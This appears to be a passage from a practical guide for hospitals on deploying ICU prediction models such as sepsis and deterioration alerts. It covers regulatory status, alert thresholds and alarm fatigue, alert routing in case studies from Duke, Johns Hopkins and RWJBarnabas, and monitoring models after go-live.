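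### Approval in the US and Europe

US law has since 2016 excluded some decision-support software from the definition of a medical device. The current interpretation is FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), which the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) issued on 6 January 2026 and reissued on 29 January. To be exempt, software has to meet all four of these conditions:

- It does not analyse medical images, or signals and patterns from measuring equipment.
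- It works with medical information of the kind clinicians use in discussing a patient's care.
- It gives a health professional recommendations, and does not issue a specific diagnosis or instruction.
- It lets the professional review the basis for a recommendation, so that they do not rely mainly on the software.

Most ICU prediction models fail at least two of the four conditions. *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance*, by FDA officials Faruq and Deoras (2026), gives software that detects sepsis from patient information and alerts staff as an example of a regulated device. Its output is too specific, and it supports a decision that staff have to make quickly. Software that uses hourly heart rates and oxygen saturations from the EHR to look for deterioration is also a device. It fails all four conditions, partly because repeated measurements count as a pattern.

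The time pressure matters because it increases automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a computer's suggestion. Someone with little time cannot weigh the other evidence. Time pressure can therefore affect whether FDA regulates the software. FDA does not intend to enforce device rules for software that estimates a patient's future risk of heart disease from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test, but it does regulate the same software if it predicts a heart event in the next 24 hours.

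The 2026 guidance is somewhat looser than the 2022 version. According to FDA Law Blog's *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, FDA deleted a statement that a risk score for a specific disease automatically counts as a specific output. This probably helps few ICU models, since a score for the risk of sepsis in the next few hours still supports an urgent decision.

Software that qualifies for the exemption doesn't need FDA review before use. Its supplier should still explain in plain language the software's purpose, intended users, required inputs, the data used to build the model and the validation results, along with anything relevant that is unknown about the patient. A hospital can reasonably ask for the same explanation of any model it buys.

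Sepsis predictors have a device class of their own. FDA puts them in class 2, the middle level of risk, and requires a submission before sale, usually to show that the product is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. It also specifies that staff should not use the software as the only basis for judging whether a patient has sepsis. Innolitics' *Software Device To Aid In The Prediction Or Diagnosis Of Sepsis* lists only two products in the class:

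- **Sepsis ImmunoScore**, from the company Prenosis, which FDA authorised in April 2024. It is for patients whose doctors already suspect sepsis and have ordered a blood culture.
- **Bayesian Health's sepsis flag**, which monitors adults continuously in emergency departments, wards and ICUs. FDA's *510(k) Premarket Notification* (2026) gives the clearance date as 30 April 2026, nearly 14 months after the application arrived.

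Epic's sepsis models, which far more hospitals have used, are not on the list. Models for other events can fall into other classes. FDA's *Medical Devices; Cardiovascular Devices; Classification of the Adjunctive Predictive Cardiovascular Indicator* (2022) put devices that predict cardiovascular events in class 2.

The evidence for Bayesian Health's clearance is an example of what FDA accepts. The company tested its product on past records of 7,732 hospital stays at four hospitals, using software and doctors' reviews to decide which patients had sepsis. According to Innolitics' *Bayesian Health Sepsis Flagging Device* (2026), the product flagged 79.4% of stays with sepsis and left 89.5% of the others unflagged. The clearance did not rest on a trial of patient outcomes. The figures combine the three settings, and models such as Epic's rank patients less accurately in ICUs than elsewhere. A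 hospital that buys a cleared product therefore still needs a silent run in its own unit.

The silent run may need approval too. In the US, it typically qualifies for a faster ethics review, but the ethics board has to determine whether the software is a medical device, according to *A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research*.

A CE mark is a manufacturer's declaration that a medical device meets EU requirements. NAVOY's kidney model has one, but Persson and colleagues still planned a silent period at every new hospital. The EU's medical device and AI laws may both apply to an ICU model, and the US has transparency rules for models that EHR suppliers provide. A hospital should have its legal staff confirm the current requirements and deadlines before setting a go-live date.

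### Setting the threshold by staff time

Suppose a 24-bed ICU scores every patient hourly, which produces 576 scores a day. The model predicts whether an event will occur within the next 24 hours, and the unit has 80 events a year. Since 24 hourly scores fall in the 24 hours before each event, 1,920 of the year's roughly 210,000 scores, or about 1%, are followed by an event within that window. On an average day, that is 5.3 scores, and the other 571 have no event within 24 hours.

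The table compares two thresholds, assuming staff need three minutes to deal with an alert. Each hospital should replace that figure with its own timing.

| | Lower threshold | Higher threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity per scoring | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| Specificity per scoring | 0.78 | 0.95 |
| True alerts a day | 4.2 | 3.2 |
| False alerts a day | 126 | 29 |
| All alerts a day | 130 | 32 |
| Share of alerts that are true | 3.2% | 10% |
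| Staff time a day | 6.5 hours | 1.6 hours |
| Due scorings without an alert, a day | 1.1 | 2.1 |

With the lower threshold, an alert goes off every 11 minutes, day and night. With the higher one, an alert goes off every 45 minutes, but the model misses 40%, rather than 20%, of the scorings in which an event is due. Each extra true alert from the lower threshold comes with 92 extra false ones, which take up more than four hours of staff time. Few units would accept that many false alerts for one more warning of an event that a nurse might have noticed anyway.

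The 2.1 missed scorings may not mean that any patient is missed, because the model scores each patient 24 times in the day before an event and one alert may be enough. If the hourly errors were independent, almost every patient would get at least one alert, even at a sensitivity of 0.60. But a patient's measurements change little from hour to hour, so the model tends to repeat its mistakes, and some patients will set off alerts all day while others set off none. Only the silent run can show how many patients the higher threshold misses entirely and how much later it flags the rest.

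A hospital can also choose the threshold based on available staff time. If staff can spare two hours a day, they can handle 40 alerts, or 7% of the 576 scorings. The team then finds the score that 7% of scorings exceeded in the silent run and checks how many patients the model would have missed at that threshold. If it would have missed too many, the unit has to find more staff time, improve the model or leave it switched off.

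The prediction period also matters. If the model predicted only the next three hours, one of the same 80 events would follow within that period in about 0.1% of scorings. The lower threshold would still produce about 127 alerts a day, but only one in 240 would be true.

### Why published accuracy overstates the share of true alerts

The sensitivity and specificity in the first column are the ones NAVOY Sepsis had in Malmö. Published figures are often calculated per patient, so a hospital may not be able to put them straight into this calculation, which needs figures per scoring. With a specificity of 0.95 per patient, 5 in 100 patients without the event receive at least one alert. With a specificity of 0.95 per scoring, a patient who stays five days without the event, and so is scored 120 times, receives six false alerts on average.

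Persson and colleagues tested the kidney model on one four-hour stretch of data per ICU stay. For patients who developed kidney injury, the stretch ended exactly 12 hours before onset. In this test, 22% of patients developed the injury, and 63% of those the model flagged were true cases. If the model scored patients every hour with the same sensitivity and specificity, and 1% of scores came before an injury, only about 6% of alerts would be true. The real figure could be higher or lower, because hourly accuracy can't be worked out from one stretch per patient.

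Bayesian Health's figures differ depending on whether they count patients or flags. About 3% of the stays involved sepsis, so the accuracy per stay implies that roughly 19% of flagged patients had it. Only 11.7% of individual flags were correct, probably because patients without sepsis were flagged repeatedly.

The most useful figures for a hospital are the share of events with at least one timely alert and the share of alerts that are true. *RMS*, a paper on a system that monitors breathing in ICU patients, reports both. The system predicted 80% of respiratory failure episodes, and 45% of its alarms were correct. It predicted 65% of the episodes more than 10 hours ahead. Its share of true alarms was far higher than at either threshold in the table, though respiratory failure is common in ICUs, which raises that share.

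### Alarm fatigue

Alarm fatigue is the loss of attention caused by frequent false alarms. In an ICU, a prediction model adds its alerts to those of monitors, ventilators and infusion pumps.

If each nurse in the 24-bed unit looks after two patients and works 12-hour shifts, the lower threshold produces five or six alerts per nurse per shift. With 80 events a year in the unit, a nurse will have a patient with an event about once in 110 shifts, and over those shifts will receive nearly 600 alerts, about 570 of them false. A conscientious nurse may examine the patient carefully after each of the first 20 alerts, but by the 200th may reasonably expect another false alarm and look only briefly. The higher threshold reduces the total to about 145 alerts, 130 of them false.

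Alarm fatigue therefore weakens the argument for high sensitivity. If staff respond properly to nine in ten alerts at the higher threshold, they act on 54% of the due scorings. If they respond properly to only half at the lower threshold, they act on 40%. These response rates are invented to illustrate how a more sensitive model can lead to fewer useful responses.

Fewer alerts can also be dangerous, because nurses who come to trust the model may take the absence of an alert as reassurance. At the higher threshold, 40% of due scorings produce no alert. Faruq and Deoras count failing to act because the software gave no prompt as a form of automation bias.

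### Ways to cut alerts and what they risk

**Suppressing repeats.** If the software scores patients hourly and sends an alert each time the score is above the threshold, a patient who stays above it for 24 hours sets off 24 alerts. A six-hour pause after each alert would cut that to four. But the patient may get worse during the pause, or the nurse who dismissed the alert may go home and the next nurse may never see one. The software can reduce these risks by ending the pause when the score rises by a set amount and by showing earlier alerts at handover. A wrong first judgement also does more harm when the pause is long.

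Software can use tiers, showing a mild warning on a screen and interrupting staff only when the evidence is stronger. Gupta, Chauhan and colleagues (2024) tried this in *Improving sepsis prediction in intensive care with SepsisAI*, using archived data from ICU patients at two US hospital systems. Their model issued a warning whenever its hourly score passed 0.5, and an alert only after three warnings within five hours.

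| | Any warning | Alert after three warnings in five hours |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity per patient | 93% | 88% |
| Specificity per patient | 80% | 97% |
| Median lead time | 6 hours | 4 hours |

Half of the test patients had sepsis, which made the share of true alerts look much higher than it would be in a real unit. At the 7% rate in the full data, 1,000 patients would include 72 with sepsis. Warnings would flag 67 of them and 185 others, while alerts would flag about 63 and 30 others. The rule would spare staff about 155 false flags but miss three or four more patients with sepsis. It would also give staff less notice of the other cases. A quarter of the alerts came two hours or less before onset, which leaves little time to respond.

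Waiting for repeated warnings is riskiest for patients who deteriorate quickly, since they may not have three hours. Gupta and colleagues excluded patients who developed sepsis within four hours of arriving in the ICU. Their absolute figures may not hold up in live use. They report an AUROC of about 0.95, whereas Siddappa and colleagues, using a data set of the same 40,336 patients, got about 0.8 with most of their methods. The finding that waiting reduces false alerts but also reduces sensitivity and lead time is more dependable, because it follows from the rule itself.

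The software can withhold a score when key inputs are missing or too old. This prevents alerts based on a faulty feed and low scores based on old laboratory results, as happened in Bern. But patients with missing data are often new arrivals whose blood results are not back yet, and some are very ill, like the early sepsis cases that Wong and colleagues left out of their test. Staff can also mistake a blank for a low risk, so the screen should show "no score" and the reason.

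The team can try these rules on the stored scores from the silent run without sending staff any alerts. For each rule, it counts the alerts per day, the patients missed and the lead time lost. It should choose a rule using the first part of the run and test it on the rest, because the winning rule will look better on the patients used to choose it than it really is. With 62 events, an even split leaves only about 31 for the test and a margin of error of 14 percentage points, so a hospital that wants to compare many rules should plan a longer run or include another unit.

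## Deciding who receives the prediction and what they do with it

An alert threshold roughly determines how many alerts a unit will get, but the hospital still has to decide who receives them, whether they interrupt that person, where they appear, how much explanation they include and what should happen next. Even a model that ranks patients well may have no effect if no one is responsible for responding to it.

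### The choices

| Recipient | What they can do at once | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Bedside nurse | Examine the patient and check whether a reading is real | Already answers the monitor's alarms, and needs a doctor for most treatment orders |
| ICU doctor | Order tests and treatment | Covers many patients, and may be in the middle of a procedure |
| Separate team, such as a rapid response team | Screen the alerts and pass on only those that matter | Does not know the patient, and needs staff day and night |
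| Pharmacist | Prepare an antibiotic and chase a late order | Can help only with drug treatment |

Sending alerts to a separate team suits wards better than ICUs. On a ward, a rapid response team brings intensive care skills to a patient whose nurse may be caring for six others. An ICU already has those skills at the bedside, so a second team would add little beyond an extra phone call. The unit could instead alert the nurse coordinating the shift, who keeps an overview of every bed.

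Pharmacists are a less obvious choice of recipient. The review *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine* describes a randomised project with 598 emergency department patients who had sepsis. An EHR flag combined with an automatic message to a pharmacist cut the median time to antibiotics from 3.0 to 2.3 hours. The comparison group received standard care, so the effect of messaging the pharmacist can't be separated from the effect of the flag.

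A page or a pop-up interrupts people, while a coloured score on the patient list is seen only when someone looks. If staff check the list once an hour, a new warning goes unseen for 30 minutes on average. If they check it only at handover every 12 hours, the average delay is six hours. That is acceptable for a prediction of kidney injury within two days, but a sepsis warning given three hours ahead would usually be seen too late.

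The expected response should be specific enough for a new staff member to follow. For example, the bedside nurse examines the patient within 15 minutes and calls the doctor if the blood pressure has fallen or the patient is newly confused. The unit also needs to name a substitute for when that nurse is busy. If an alert goes to a nurse and a doctor at once, each may assume the other will deal with it.

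### Sepsis Watch at Duke

In November 2018, Duke University Hospital in North Carolina began using Sepsis Watch in its emergency department. The model predicted whether a patient would develop sepsis within four hours. Its developers did not train it for use in ICUs.

The team's own account, *Real-World Integration of a Sepsis Deep Learning Technology Into Routine Clinical Care*, explains why the alerts did not go to emergency department staff. Earlier alerts for deterioration at Duke had caused alarm fatigue without improving outcomes, so the clinicians on the project doubted that frontline staff should receive more of them. They chose the rapid response nurses, who came from the cardiac ICU, according to Duke Institute for Health Innovation's *Sepsis Watch*. The work went as follows:

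1. The model rescored every emergency patient each hour, and a separate set of rules checked every five minutes whether anyone already met the criteria for sepsis. A web application on the nurse's tablet showed each patient as a coloured card: black for those who met the criteria, red for high risk, orange for medium and yellow for low.
2. For a black or red card, the nurse read the patient's chart and then phoned the emergency doctor in charge.
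3. If the doctor agreed that the patient probably had sepsis, the nurse moved the patient to a treatment list. Emergency department staff still gave all the care.
4. The nurse checked whether staff had completed the tests and treatments due within three and six hours, and phoned again if something was missing.
5. The nurse left a note in the EHR so that the admitting doctor could finish any remaining steps.

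On an average day, about 14 patients met the criteria and about seven more were at high risk, so only a third of the cases came from the prediction model and the rest from fixed rules. Much of the nurses' work was making sure that others finished the treatment. Before Sepsis Watch, only 51% of the department's sepsis patients received antibiotics, a lactate test and a blood culture within three hours.

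The rapid response nurses had previously had little contact with emergency doctors, so the team spent nearly 12 hours a week building working relationships in the four weeks before the system went live. Nurses practised on a test version with invented patients, and the first user was a nurse who had helped design the system. Clinicians, not developers, promoted it to their colleagues. The team called it a tool and never used the term "artificial intelligence" in its communications.

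Even so, the nurses had to work out much of the job themselves. Sandhu, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Integrating a Machine Learning System Into Clinical Workflows*, interviewed eight of the nurses and seven emergency doctors, starting four months after go-live. The nurses had written their own telephone scripts. One nurse always mentioned a detail from the chart, such as a cough or a lactate test already done, so the doctor would know it was not a cold call. Some doctors asked at first who was calling, and worried that they might face a malpractice claim if they chose not to treat a patient. If the doctor was busy resuscitating someone, the nurse might wait an hour or two to get through.

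Doctors also asked why the model had flagged a patient. Dina Sarro, one of the nurses, said in the magazine article *AI Can Help Patients—but Only If Doctors Understand It*, "I wouldn't have a good answer because it's based on an algorithm." Elish and Watkins, in *Repairing Innovation*, call what the nurses did repair work, because a new system disrupts how people deal with each other and somebody has to mend that. At Duke, nurses had to advise doctors who outranked them, tactfully enough that the doctors kept taking their calls. Elish and Watkins argue that hospitals and developers often overlook such work, although the technology depends on it.

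The doctors were less enthusiastic than the nurses. One described every call as "completely disruptive to workflow". Another said that a call came about an hour after every blood culture they ordered, a problem that arises when a model learns from what clinicians already suspect. A third had sent at least two patients to the ICU without getting a call about them. Several thought the system would be more useful to trainees or to hospitals with fewer resources. The sample was small, and four of the 15 had helped to develop Sepsis Watch.

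The Duke team changed the routine as problems appeared. At first the rapid response nurse phoned the nurse in charge of intake, who was supposed to pass the message on. The team soon had the rapid response nurse call the patient's bedside nurse directly. It also removed a function that hid a patient from the screen for 12 hours.

Staff spent about 8,000 hours on the project, not counting students and trainees. At 1,800 working hours a year, that is more than four years of work for one person. Some of that time went into equipment and skills that Duke reused for later models, but a hospital without its own data scientists would probably need more hours.

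### TREWS and the share of alerts that clinicians answer

At Johns Hopkins, a hospital group in Maryland and Washington, D.C., the sepsis system TREWS (Targeted Real-time Early Warning System) showed alerts inside the EHR directly to the patient's doctor, nurse practitioner or physician assistant. The clinician could open the alert, see the analysis and record whether the patient had sepsis.

Henry, Adams and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Adoption, Impact, and Factors Driving Adoption for TREWS*, followed the use of this sepsis alert system in five hospitals from April 2018 to March 2020. Most first alerts came in emergency departments. Clinicians evaluated 89% of the 31,591 alerted stays, compared with 6% to 45% of alerts in earlier systems. But the 89% includes late evaluations. Only 53% came within an hour and 73% within three, and a response after three hours may be too late for sepsis.

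Clinicians who evaluated a prediction also did not necessarily agree with it. The table covers the patients whom the researchers later identified, using their records, as having sepsis.

| Stage | Stays with sepsis | Share of all sepsis stays |
|---|---|---|
| Had sepsis | 9,805 | 100% |
| TREWS alerted | 8,033 | 82% |
| A clinician evaluated the alert | about 7,600 | 77% |
| The clinician confirmed sepsis | 5,388 | 55% |

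The largest loss came after a clinician had looked at the alert. Some of those patients may not have had sepsis yet, so rejecting the alert may have been reasonable at the time. Clinicians also confirmed sepsis in about 5,250 patients whose records did not meet the researchers' criteria. Either the criteria missed those cases or the alerts led clinicians to a wrong diagnosis. The published figures are not enough to tell these explanations apart.

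Whether an alert was evaluated promptly depended more on who received it than on which patient it concerned. Among sepsis patients not yet on antibiotics, emergency department clinicians were 1.22 times as likely as others to evaluate an alert within three hours. Clinicians who had recently used the system were also more likely to do so. Evaluations were more likely on the day shift and less likely after a day with many alerts. Clinicians were more likely to dismiss an alert for a patient who did have sepsis if the patient was younger, lacked typical symptoms or was severely ill in general, or if the alert came in the evening or at night.

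Several of these findings are a bad sign for intensive care. Nearly every ICU patient is severely ill, and the extra warning would be most useful at night, when clinicians dismissed more real cases. Practice before go-live might help, since clinicians who were more familiar with the system used it more. However, keen clinicians may have used it more from the start.

Henry and colleagues found that patients whose alert a clinician confirmed within three hours had antibiotics ordered a median of 1.85 hours sooner than patients whose alert went unanswered or was judged wrong by the clinician. Part of that gap is expected, because a doctor who has just rejected sepsis has little reason to order antibiotics. Suchi Saria, a senior researcher on the study, was affiliated with Bayesian Health, the company whose sepsis flag the FDA cleared in 2026.

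Henry and colleagues argue that relying on dedicated staff as go-betweens makes a system hard to expand, because each additional condition a hospital monitors takes more staff time. But Duke's experience suggests that a go-between can spare doctors some false alarms and follow up on missing treatment. Nobody has compared working with and without a go-between in the same hospital.

### An alert that calls the rapid response team

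In July 2026, Thomas Nahass, an intensive care physician, and colleagues published a study in the journal NEJM AI of the Epic Deterioration Index, a score that comes with Epic's EHR and rates each patient's risk of serious decline from 0 to 100. RWJBarnabas Health, a New Jersey hospital group, set it to call the rapid response team automatically. The study covers hospital patients outside the ICU.

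RWJBarnabas chose to alert its rapid response team rather than the patient's own doctor or nurse, to reduce their administrative work and avoid delays, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *RWJBarnabas sees 15% drop in mortality with Epic predictive tool*. A score of 60 or more sends a text message to the team's phones with the main reason for the alert. Lower scores only appear as green or yellow.

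Nahass and colleagues compared high-risk patients before and after the change, 23,132 in all, at 11 hospitals. RWJBarnabas Health (2026) gives the main results:

| High-risk patients | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Died in hospital | 23.1% | 18.6% |
| Had a rapid response call | 25.3% | 37.5% |

Transfers to intensive care did not rise significantly. After adjustment for differences between patients, the odds of death were 18% lower. Because death was common in this group, the risk fell by less, about 14%, from 23.1% to about 19.8%. The unadjusted odds were 24% lower, so measured differences between patients explain about a quarter of the apparent improvement. Unmeasured differences may explain more of it.

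The size of the effect is a reason for caution. For every 100 high-risk patients, about 12 more had a rapid response call and three to five fewer died. If the extra calls alone caused the drop in deaths, every three or four of them prevented one, which would be remarkable for a bedside visit. Some calls that would have happened anyway may have come earlier, but other things also changed.

At the same time, the hospital group standardised its response teams and made a full team available around the clock. Andy Anderson, its chief medical officer and a co-author of the study, described these changes in *Using AI to find patients who are getting sicker quicker* (Southwick, 2026). A hospital might get some of the same benefit without a model by staffing its team properly at night. The researchers credit a combination of staff education, greater awareness and the two kinds of alert.

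Care may also have improved over those years for unrelated reasons, and the published summary includes no comparison hospital without the alerts. The mix of high-risk patients could have changed too. If nurses measured vital signs more often after the alerts began, more patients with brief abnormal readings would have reached a score of 60, and adding these milder cases would lower the death rate even if care stayed the same. The group was also still installing Epic's EHR in some hospitals when the alerts went live across the system in March 2024, and a new EHR changes what staff record.

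*Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration*, a study with a stronger design, found more modest benefits from the same score. On four general medical wards at Stanford, nurses and doctors followed a joint routine after an alert. The researchers compared patients whose scores fell just above and just below the alert threshold. These patients should be nearly alike except for the alert, so a jump in outcomes at the threshold is probably due to the alert. Escalations of care fell by 10.4 percentage points, according to The Hospitalist, but deaths did not fall.

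A hospital has to decide how staff should respond to a prediction before it can decide what to measure. Stanford counted a rapid response call as an escalation, so fewer calls meant success, whereas in New Jersey the call was the intended response, so more calls meant the system was working.

### What staff in one cardiothoracic ICU wanted

Researchers have rarely asked ICU staff about these choices. For *Needs and barriers of healthcare teams to implement real-time AI* (2026), Barry, Purdue and colleagues spent 25 hours over three days in November 2023 in a US cardiothoracic ICU, which cares for patients after heart and lung surgery. They interviewed seven nurses, four doctors and three nurse practitioners or physician assistants. The team planned to build a model that predicts complications such as kidney injury and stroke.

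All 14 talked about alarm fatigue. One patient's room held six infusion pumps, several monitors, a ventilator and a dialysis machine. One nurse estimated that 85% of alarms were false but said staff still had to check every one. A doctor estimated that at least 99% of EHR alerts were unhelpful. These are rough impressions, but they show that staff are likely to have little patience for a new alert.

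Charting was another burden, because staff had to type readings from some devices into the record every hour and fell behind on busy shifts. Nurses liked the devices that sent readings automatically. They feared that a prediction model would need its own documentation and that its scores would take several clicks to reach in the EHR.

The staff who gave a figure wanted an alert only if the model was at least 75% sure, and one doctor wanted near certainty. Current sepsis models fall far short of this. When Wong and colleagues tested the updated Epic model, mostly outside ICUs, only 13% to 26% of flagged patients had sepsis. A unit that followed its staff's preferences would have to show most predictions without interrupting anyone and keep alerts for the few patients at very high risk. Barry and colleagues suggest visual signals for predictions several hours ahead, since staff already know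 the alarm sounds and link the loud, rapid ones with immediate danger.

The unit already had a sepsis model in its EHR but rarely used it. Staff thought it gave them no new information and did not distinguish sepsis well from cardiogenic shock, which is common among their patients and occurs when the heart pumps too little blood. Barry and colleagues did not measure the model's accuracy, but the complaint about cardiogenic shock is plausible because the hospital used the same model for all its inpatients.

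The interviews also suggest that an ICU alert could go to the bedside nurse first, and to the doctor only if the nurse confirms it or does not answer in time. Nurses usually check whether a reading is real before they involve a doctor, and one surgeon did not want to hear about a prediction until someone had validated it. Messages should go only to staff on shift, because staff complained of getting work messages on their own phones at three in the morning when they were off duty.

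The study covers one unit, and people there helped choose whom to interview. The researchers had no prototype to show staff, who were therefore reacting to an idea. Attitudes may also have changed in the nearly three years before publication.

### Do explanations build trust?

Many staff in the cardiothoracic ICU wanted to know why a model had flagged a patient. One nurse, for instance, wanted to see that a patient's risk of a pressure sore was higher because the patient had eaten poorly for a week and was hardly moving. Seeing the reasons can also help staff spot bad data. If the screen shows that a score depends on a nine-hour-old lactate result, the nurse can order a new test. Henry and colleagues think that the context shown with TREWS alerts may have helped adoption. An explanation would also have made Sarro's calls to doctors easier.

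Duke's clinical leaders accepted a model that didn't explain its predictions because it was more accurate. Sepsis has many causes, but the treatment protocol is largely the same for all of them, so they expected explanations to change little. Doctors had to examine the patient in any case. Explanations can also mislead, because they show which inputs raised the score, not what is wrong with the patient. A false alert may be more convincing when it lists "high heart rate, low blood pressure" than when it shows only a number.

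Trust at Duke seems to have depended more on experience with the model. The rapid response nurses trusted it without knowing how it worked. They saw flagged patients arrive in their own unit with sepsis, and the project team sent them weekly results. The emergency doctors saw the interruptions and the mistakes, and several asked for feedback on cases they had missed and the model had caught. A doctor in the cardiothoracic ICU similarly expected staff to believe good accuracy figures for a while and then judge for themselves. The nurses may also have been more positive because they had more training and ran the system.

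None of these studies showed staff the same alerts with and without reasons, so their conclusions about how explanations affect trust are opinion. The case for giving reasons is stronger when staff use them to check an alert. If the reason is "blood culture ordered", a doctor who ordered it can dismiss the alert at once. A sensible screen would show the score, its recent trend and the age of the data, with the main reasons one click away. The unit should also regularly tell staff what happened to the patients the model flagged and to those it missed.

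### Signs of a poor fit

A poor fit usually shows in staff behavior before anyone complains. Some signs appear in the EHR's alert log, but others are visible only to someone who spends a shift on the unit.

| Sign | Possible cause | First thing to try |
|---|---|---|
| Staff close most alerts within seconds | The alert tells them nothing new, or they no longer trust it | Ask them about ten recent alerts |
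| Alerts stay unanswered on some shifts | The named recipient is busy or absent | Name a substitute and a time limit |
| Staff pass messages by another route | The official recipient cannot act | Send the alert to the person who can |
| Staff keep paper notes beside the software | The screen lacks something they need | Collect the notes and see what they record |
| Nurses wait before passing on an alert | They cannot defend it with the data available | Show reasons, or agree what to say |
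| Staff share one login or leave a screen open | Opening the tool takes too long | Open it from the patient's record |

A workaround can also be a good solution. Duke's nurses kept a standard paper form beside the tablet. When the team updated the software, it did not try to get rid of the form, but added longer comments and a marker for treatments that doctors had ordered but staff had not yet given.

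Quick dismissals also need careful interpretation. A nurse who dismisses an alert in four seconds has not reviewed the chart, but does not need to if the patient started antibiotics an hour ago. The unit should split the dismissed alerts by whether the patient was already receiving treatment. If most of the patients were, the software can stop alerting for treated patients. If staff dismiss alerts just as fast for untreated patients, they have probably stopped reading them.

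## Monitoring, correcting and withdrawing a model in use

After go-live, a hospital has to keep monitoring missing inputs, the number of alerts, how staff respond to them, the model's accuracy, and differences in accuracy between groups of patients. Few suppliers and hospitals plan for this monitoring. According to *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025), only 9% of the AI healthcare tools registered with the FDA have a post-deployment surveillance plan. *Implementation and Updating of Clinical Prediction Models* (Saelmans, Seinen and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 56 models in clinical use across all of medicine and found that developers had updated only 13% of them after go-live.

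### What to watch and who owns it

Accuracy is the slowest of the five to show a problem. In the 24-bed unit with 80 events a year, an alert threshold that catches 60% of events should catch 12 of 20 in a quarter. The margin of error on that quarterly rate is about 21 percentage points, so a fall to 45% could go unnoticed for most of a year. A missing input or a jump in alerts can show up the same day.

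| What to watch | Check | How often | Owner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing or old inputs | Share of beds without a recent value for each input, compared with the silent run | Continuously, by software | IT staff who run the data feed |
| Alert count | Alerts per day and per shift, compared with the silent run | Daily by software, weekly by a person | Model steward |
| Accuracy | Share of events flagged, share of alerts that were true, calibration | Quarterly | Data scientist, with a clinician who reviews cases |
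| Patient groups | The same figures by sex, age and ethnicity | Every 6 to 12 months | Data scientist, who reports to the oversight board |
| Staff response | Time to respond, dismissals, and orders after alerts | Monthly | Senior ICU nurse and doctor |

The Digital Medicine Society recommends appointing a model steward, one named person who is accountable for the model as a whole. It also recommends a board of clinical, data, IT and safety leaders that can stop a model.

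A unit can use the silent run to set a normal range for its daily alert count. If alerts were independent, a unit that expects 32 a day would get between 21 and 43 on about 19 days in 20. Real counts vary more, because one very sick patient can set off several alerts.

Monitoring a model's inputs can reveal unannounced changes. Clalit Health Services, an Israeli health organisation, uses a model outside hospitals to predict which patients with chronic illnesses will need admission within a year. Noori and colleagues report that in mid-2023 its monitoring software detected a shift in the results of one blood test, lactate dehydrogenase, after the laboratories had switched to a new test kit in March. In a simulation without a correction, the predicted risk for about 1% of patients shifted by more than one percentage point after 18 months. This effect is small, but a similar change in lactate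 could affect a sepsis model much more, because lactate is one of its main inputs.

Davis, Embí and Matheny (2024), in *Sustainable deployment of clinical prediction tools*, point out that hospitals have long relied on user complaints to find faults. They want complaints to be the last resort, because by the time users complain, patients may have been at risk and staff may have lost trust. They suggest that data scientists lead the automatic monitoring, while clinicians and IT staff watch for planned changes, such as a software update or a new treatment guideline. IT staff need a list of every model and its inputs for this, so that they can check which models use a laboratory code before anyone changes it.

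Staff responses to alerts are harder to interpret. In an ICU in Ho Chi Minh City, Noori and colleagues followed 15 tetanus patients wearing sensors that sent data to a model predicting severe disease. The doctor assigned to assess the alerts ignored them more often for the sickest patients. This could reflect fatigue, uncertainty about the alerts, or deterioration that was already obvious.

According to the Institute for Healthcare Improvement (IHI), most health systems lack the staff and money for comprehensive monitoring, and no ready-made software covers it. A small hospital could start by checking the model's inputs and alert counts, which doesn't require waiting for patients' outcomes.

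### BEACON and MedLog in Bern

BEACON, the ICU model from Bern whose risk estimates fell as laboratory results aged, consists of two models, one for circulatory failure and one for respiratory failure. The circulatory model turns 25 measurements into almost 600 inputs, such as trends. Circulatory failure here means lactate above 2 mmol/L plus either low blood pressure or treatment with drugs that support the circulation.

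The developers trained BEACON on patients admitted up to 2018. When the hospital changed its data system in 2024, the team had to match every input to its new source. They tested the models on archived data from the new system and briefly ran them silently before showing alerts to clinicians. BEACON now recalculates each patient's risk every five minutes. The team set its alert threshold to catch 80% of events in archived data. After each alert, the software sends no more for a set time, which lengthens for patients who remain at high risk.

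To monitor BEACON, Noori and colleagues used MedLog, a format they designed for recording every run of a medical AI model. Each record has nine fields:

| Field | What it could hold for one BEACON run |
|---|---|
| Header | Time of the run and an identifying number |
| Model | Name and version |
| User | The scheduled program that started the run |
| Target | The patient |
| Inputs | The measurements and their ages |
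| Internal artifacts | How much each input contributed to the score |
| Outputs | Both risk scores and whether an alert went out |
| Outcomes | Whether organ failure followed, and which tests staff ordered |
| Feedback | Comments from staff |

The software creates the record when a run starts and adds the outcome later, so even failed runs are recorded. Over 114 days, Bern's log collected 223,840 records from 212 admissions, or about 3.7 days per admission at one record every five minutes. The team stored pointers to the values in its existing database so that it could add MedLog to the live system with few changes.

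The log includes runs that produced no alert as well as those that did, because staff can complain about an unnecessary alert but are unlikely to notice a missing one.

**Alerts at admission.** Staff had complained that BEACON sounded too often when patients arrived. Noori and colleagues found that 16.5% of all alerts came in the first hour, which made up about 1% of the monitored time. The alert rate in that hour was similar for patients who later developed organ failure and those who did not, so these alerts carried little information. They also came when doctors were already at the bedside. The team stopped sending doctors alerts from the first hour. A hospital that copies this rule should ensure that a withheld alert does not start the silent period, or the first alert a doctor sees could come much later than intended.

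Among patients who went on to have circulatory failure within eight hours, the average predicted risk was 0.18 when the last lactate result was less than two hours old and 0.01 when it was more than 22 hours old. A low score could therefore mean that nobody had measured the patient's lactate recently, and a doctor could easily take it as reassurance.

The developers of the circulatory model, first described in *Machine learning for early prediction of circulatory failure* (2019), had expected such an effect and tested for it by thinning out the archived measurements to regular intervals. They found little effect, but they had left out times with no blood pressure or lactate value, which are the times when data are oldest. Some of the fall in Bern may be legitimate, since doctors order fewer tests for patients who look well, and a patient can look well hours before deteriorating. Because the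 log keeps the inputs, the team could check by rerunning the model on the same records and changing only the age of the lactate result.

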